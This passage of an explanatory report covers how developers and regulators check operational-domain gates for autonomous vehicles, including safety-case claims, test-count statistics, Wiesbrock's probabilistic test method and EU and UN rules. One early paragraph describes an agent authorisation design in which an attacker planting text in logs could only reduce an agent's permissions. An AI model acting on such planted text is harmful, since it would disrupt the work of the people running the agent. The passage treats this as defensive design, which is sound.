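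Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, combine the two methods in a design for hospital administration. Where possible, they replace a vague concept with a measurement: "hemodynamic instability", for example, can become a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. A model interprets free text only when no such measurement is adequate, and if its confidence is low, the system requests a revision or refers the case to a person. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated the design only on past patient records.

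Developers can also use a model's judgement to withdraw permissions but never to grant them. *Always-On Agents* describes an authorisation scheme in which a user's stated intent can reduce what an agent may do but cannot extend it. In the database example, a model that noticed signs of trouble in the logs could switch the agent to read-only, but only the incident register and an engineer could restore write access. An attacker who planted text in the logs could interrupt the agent's work but could not restore its write access.

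## How can a developer show that the gate works, and what do regulators require?

A developer who says that a gate works is making at least five claims. Each needs its own evidence, because if any of them is false, the system can end up in the wrong mode or be dangerous in the right one.

| Claim | Evidence | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The domain is drawn correctly | Records of errors and the conditions in which they occurred | The written limits barely predicted the runway detector's errors |
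| The classifier recognises the domain | Tests in labelled states, including rare ones | Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| Each mode is safe in its states | Tests of each mode and of the fallback | A Waymo slowed down for floodwater in San Antonio and drove in |
| Transitions finish in time | Measured delays, including when the whole fleet needs help | Requests for confirmation formed a backlog during San Francisco's power cut |
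| Permissions return only when they should | Checks of the recovery rules and of earlier restorations | Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after freeway driving resumed |

A safety case combines these claims. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The argument divides the overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, analysis or proof.

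The claims also depend on each other. For example, if tests show that switching to the fallback takes longer than planned, the safe speed in fog falls. The engineers responsible for full mode then have to lower its speed limit, even if their own tests all passed.

A developer can prove some claims about the gate. The fog gate has three modes and a few transitions, so a program can check every path and confirm that none leads directly from disabled to full. But nobody can list every flooded street that a camera might film, so the claim that the system recognizes them has to rest on test results.

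### How many tests a rare state needs

Let *p* be the probability that the gate misses a flooded road. The chance of no misses in *n* independent exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 exposures without a miss. If a car meets a flooded road once every 1,000 operating hours, 3,000 exposures take 3 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving 20 hours a day would need just over four years to log those hours.

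The developer usually needs more than 3,000 exposures. With one miss, it takes about 4,700 to support the same limit. If engineers change the classifier to correct the miss, the earlier exposures may no longer apply to the new version, in which case the count starts again. A good gate can also fail the test by chance. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 exposures without a miss.

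The exposures must also be independent, so a hundred taxis on the same flooded street do not count as a hundred exposures.

Testing the five parts separately takes more exposures than testing the whole gate. If each part can fail in up to 0.1% of exposures, the gate could fail in up to 0.5%. To keep the total below 0.1%, the developer could allow each part 0.02%, which takes 15,000 exposures per part to test. An end-to-end test needs only 3,000, but a miss does not immediately show which part failed.

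### What simulation and staged tests add

A simulator can quickly produce thousands of floods with different depths, lighting and speeds, without endangering anyone. The results apply to real roads only if simulated water affects the simulated sensors the way real water affects real ones.

Staged tests use real sensors and real water, but they usually repeat the same few arrangements. A flooded test track may lack the parked cars, reflections and rubbish of a flooded city street. If the classifier relies on any of these, a good result on the track will not carry over to the street.

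Developers can use staged tests to check the simulator. Suppose a gate handles 3,000 simulated floods without a miss, which by the 3/*n* rule limits its simulated miss rate to 0.1%. The team then stages 100 of these scenes in reality, and the gate handles them all. By the same rule, up to 3% of scenes could still go well in the simulator and badly on the road, so the real miss rate could be as high as 3.1%. Staging more scenes would lower that figure, but simulating more floods would hardly change it, so simulation is better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare.

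European law also forbids approving a fully automated vehicle on the basis of simulation alone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to compare their simulations with physical tests, estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary.

### Modelling how often each condition occurs

A test result also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its average accuracy will be 94% in a test with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and 86% if those numbers are swapped. In Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, its accuracy on randomly taken photographs would be 90.7%. A gate's measured miss rate likewise depends on the shares of rain, fog and snow in its tests.

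Wiesbrock's method, published in September 2026, adds probabilities to the description of an ODD:

1. Engineers list the objects and conditions in the domain and divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.
2. They estimate how often each class occurs and describe how the properties affect each other. For example, there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days.
3. Algorithms turn this into a Bayesian network, which gives a probability for every combination of classes.
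4. The tester draws combinations at random according to these probabilities and picks exact values within each class.

In Wiesbrock's method, the software recalculates the Bayesian network's probability tables when an engineer adds or changes a class. Engineers who built the network directly would have to write a table for each property, with probabilities for every combination of the properties that affect it. Those tables would be impractical to maintain for a domain with many properties.

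The worked example is a simplified domain for an automatic train. The model describes a track as a series of sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. High-speed lines have fewer and gentler curves than regional lines. The model also includes four kinds of signal, each with a state and a position along the track, as well as weather, roads that cross the line and a few other road and rail users. A random draw might produce a regional line with a sharp left curve and a signal close by, in rain and strong wind.

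Wiesbrock also gives a formula for when to stop testing. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 0.1% and the developer expects a true rate of 0.05%. To have a 5% chance of rejecting a system that good and a 5% chance of accepting one right at the limit, the developer needs about 31,500 test cases. That is about ten times as many as the 3/*n* rule requires, but the test tolerates some failures, so a good system will usually pass.

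The method can reweight existing test results that have the wrong mix of classes, much like the calibration examples discussed earlier, as long as the tests include every class.

Drawing test conditions according to how often they occur works poorly for rare dangers. If 1 draw in 100,000 contains a flood, the tester needs 300 million draws to get 3,000 floods. The tester can instead include a flood in every test and draw only the other conditions, so the street, light and traffic still vary realistically.

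Wiesbrock uses the same technique to check for discrimination. In the example, a system may miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin, so its average roughly meets the limit even though its rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Wiesbrock argues that the system must meet the limit for each group. A gate needs separate limits for states such as rain and floods for the same reason.

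The result is only as reliable as the estimated probabilities. Each class should also be narrow enough that the system fails about equally often throughout it. "Water on the road" would be too broad if a car recognises puddles but not currents. Wiesbrock concedes that it is hardly possible to achieve this uniformity systematically.

### The EU regulation

Regulation 2022/1426 has applied since September 2022. It covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points or in automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026 and added rules for parking.

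| | General rules | Additional rules for automated parking |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer declares | Maximum speed, road types, countries or areas, and road and weather conditions | A maximum speed of no more than 30 km/h, a safety distance and the smallest road user the system can detect |
| What the system detects | Whether it may start, whether a condition no longer holds, and approaching exits from the domain | Whether the place is suitable for starting or ending a trip |
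| What happens at the boundary | The vehicle stops in the safest possible place and warns its operator, if it has one | The vehicle may continue at once if it only appeared to leave the domain |
| When it may leave the stopped state | After self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone | Also when a person drives it manually |
| When the rules took effect | September 2022 | March 24, 2026 |

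The system must recognise at least seven kinds of condition: rain or snow, time of day, light, fog or mist, road markings, road category and, where relevant, geographical area. The list is not exhaustive, and the manufacturer must also describe the required road conditions. But the list does not mention water on the road, so a manufacturer that had overlooked floods would not notice the omission by checking it.

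The regulation treats roadworks differently, as something the car must respond to within its domain. If roadworks are part of the domain, the approval tests must include signs, cones and access restrictions. An authority could discover a failure like Waymo's in Phoenix before the vehicle entered service, if the test closures resembled the ones the car would meet.

During a normal stop, the vehicle should brake at no more than 4 m/s². Passengers can tolerate braking this hard, but gentler braking led to many rear-end collisions in the simulations by Brettin and colleagues. The manufacturer therefore cannot treat keeping within the limit as proof that a stop in traffic is safe.

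Authorities also test for needless restrictions. They must confirm that a vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking a lane with too many stopping manoeuvres. They check how it responds to lost connections and to the absence of a remote operator. But they test one automated vehicle at a time, so the tests would not reveal a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

The regulation's recovery rule is weaker than the one Oktenli proposes for weapons. A vehicle must confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, but it may use its own self-checks to do so, and the regulation sets no minimum period of good readings. If a faulty sensor triggered the stop, its readings could therefore help to clear the vehicle to drive again.

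The rule for automated parking does not require a vehicle to stop when a brief positioning error makes it appear to be outside its domain. This prevents needless stops on a garage ramp, but the rule sets no limit on how long the error may last. At 30 km/h, a car travels 17 metres in two seconds, which is far enough to actually leave a small parking area.

### Reporting under the EU regulation

A manufacturer must report critical events, such as a collision that causes an injury requiring medical help, without delay. It has one month to report operation outside the ODD, or a failure to reach a minimal risk condition, if it needs to remedy the problem. It must also include such events in an annual report, with rates per hour or kilometre.

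These reports depend partly on the monitor they are meant to check. If a car does not detect that it has left its domain, it may not record the exit. The manufacturer would then have to find the exit by comparing the car's route with other records, such as flood reports or road closures.

The reporting list has no separate entry for needless stops, but the vehicle must record the time, position, software version and, where appropriate, reason for each stopping manoeuvre. A manufacturer could review these records to count the needless stops. The software version also helps in applying the 3/*n* rule, because it separates the hours driven before an update from those driven afterwards.

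Approval can come with a limit on sales. The EU approves driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The 2026 amendment is intended to lift that limit first for automated parking.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common text that other countries, such as the United States, can adapt.

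The Regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30 to object, and the Regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which is sooner than the formal timetable allows.

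The Global Technical Regulation has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), national authorities must also still approve vehicles under the UN Regulation before they can be used on the road.

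Both sets of rules require a safety case, an audited safety management system, credible tests, a data recorder and monitoring after the vehicle enters service. The rules rely on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

More detail about the domain appears in comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's association, on the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation:

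- **Declaration.** The manufacturer states the conditions in which the system is designed to work, using a definition of the ODD in line with the SAE one.
- **Detection.** If a person is the fallback, the system must keep checking that they are awake and correctly seated before it hands over control.
- **Recovery.** After a collision, the vehicle stays where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance objects that help may be far away.
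- **Reporting.** Reportable events include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance considers both thresholds too low, since a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable.

A vehicle that reaches the boundary of its operational design domain has to perform a fallback. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes a proposal to change "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in two entries of the Global Technical Regulation. The new wording is more cautious because a stopped car can still be in danger.

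The wording on detection is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records a proposal to count animals as road users. Experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects.

### European aviation guidance

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor whether a component's inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is assured. The system should alert users when the inputs fall outside these limits.

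Checking the distribution as well as the range can catch more failures, such as the one in the runway test by Dario and colleagues, where the domain monitor missed thick fog. A concept paper is non-binding guidance, and developers still have to decide what counts as "unusual".

### Should the rules set numbers?

The EU regulation lets the manufacturer decide where the domain ends. It requires the vehicle to anticipate exits, but does not specify how many seconds ahead or set a maximum miss rate for recognising the boundary. The US directive on autonomous weapons is similarly unspecific in requiring "sufficient confidence".

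The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues for objective, measurable criteria. The UN rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, but the January draft did not define how well such a driver performs or how to prove that a car matches it. The draft also required manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many were enough. Two authorities could therefore reach different decisions about the same evidence. US law requires safety standards to be measurable because manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

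However, the Alliance does not want regulators to set a numerical standard for human-level driving yet. It quotes NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist", and recommends "absence of unreasonable risk" in the meantime. That standard is no easier to measure, and it gives manufacturers more freedom, which the Alliance's members have an interest in keeping.

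A numerical safety limit can also be impossible to verify before a vehicle enters service. A footnote in the EU regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million operating hours, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the 3/*n* rule, showing directly that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million operating hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles operating 10 hours a day would need about five and a half years, and the manufacturer would almost certainly change the software in that time.

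A limit on missed restrictions alone would also favour gates that hardly ever open, since a car that never leaves its depot has no missed restrictions. A regulator would need a second limit on needless restrictions, and separate figures for states such as fog and flooding. Those figures would differ between a parking system and a motorway lorry, which is a good reason not to use a single table for all vehicles.

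The Alliance wants manufacturers to be able to make small adjustments to the domain without full recertification. This is reasonable for adding a few streets similar to those already covered, but even a small change can add a new hazard. For example, raising a rainfall limit by 1 mm/h could expose the system to standing water for the first time. The amount of new testing should depend on which states the change adds.

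Regulators could begin with quantities that a test can measure directly. The EU regulation already does this for emergency braking. If a vehicle cuts in front of an automated car that is closing on it at 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision whenever at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact, provided the other vehicle was visible beforehand. A similar rule for the operational design domain could require a warning early enough for the declared fallback to finish. An authority could test this on a track by bringing the vehicle to the limit of its domain, without waiting for millions of hours of driving.
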